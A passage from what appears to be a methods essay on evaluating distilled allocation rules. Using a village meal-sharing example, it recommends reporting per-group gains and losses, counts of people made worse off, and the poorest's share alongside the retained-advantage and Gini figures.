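The result covers one-off decisions about who gets a place. It doesn't directly apply to weighted-sum formulas or to policies that change people's later behaviour. It also covers only efficiency and equity, not the value of being able to check a rule or appeal against it. For a distilled tree, it is a good reason to check each final branch for people whom the tree wrongly treats alike.

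### What to report beside retained advantage

The most useful addition is a table of each group's returns under the baseline, the rule and the optimised policy. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results, and include those that the dropped variables would have distinguished. They should report each group's differences in meals, money or health rather than its retained advantage. Household A gains 70 meals from the rule and 10 from the network, so its retained advantage would be an uninformative 700%.

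The report should also state how many people do worse than under the baseline, how much the worst-affected lose, and what the poorest receive. A measure of overall inequality is useful but can't replace these figures. In the village, the Gini coefficient is 0.10 under equal shares, 0.11 under the rule and 0.03 under the network. The rise from 0.10 to 0.11 barely reflects that the poorest household lost 20 meals while every other household gained at least 70.

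Researchers can also break down the one-step losses by group to find which of the rule's decisions cause the harm. If most of household D's loss comes from years when a neighbour leaves a field unsown, the villagers could base the grant on each household's land quality, which is harder to fake than a bad harvest. Researchers should then let the simulated households adapt to the new rule and recalculate the whole table, because a different household may now bear the loss.
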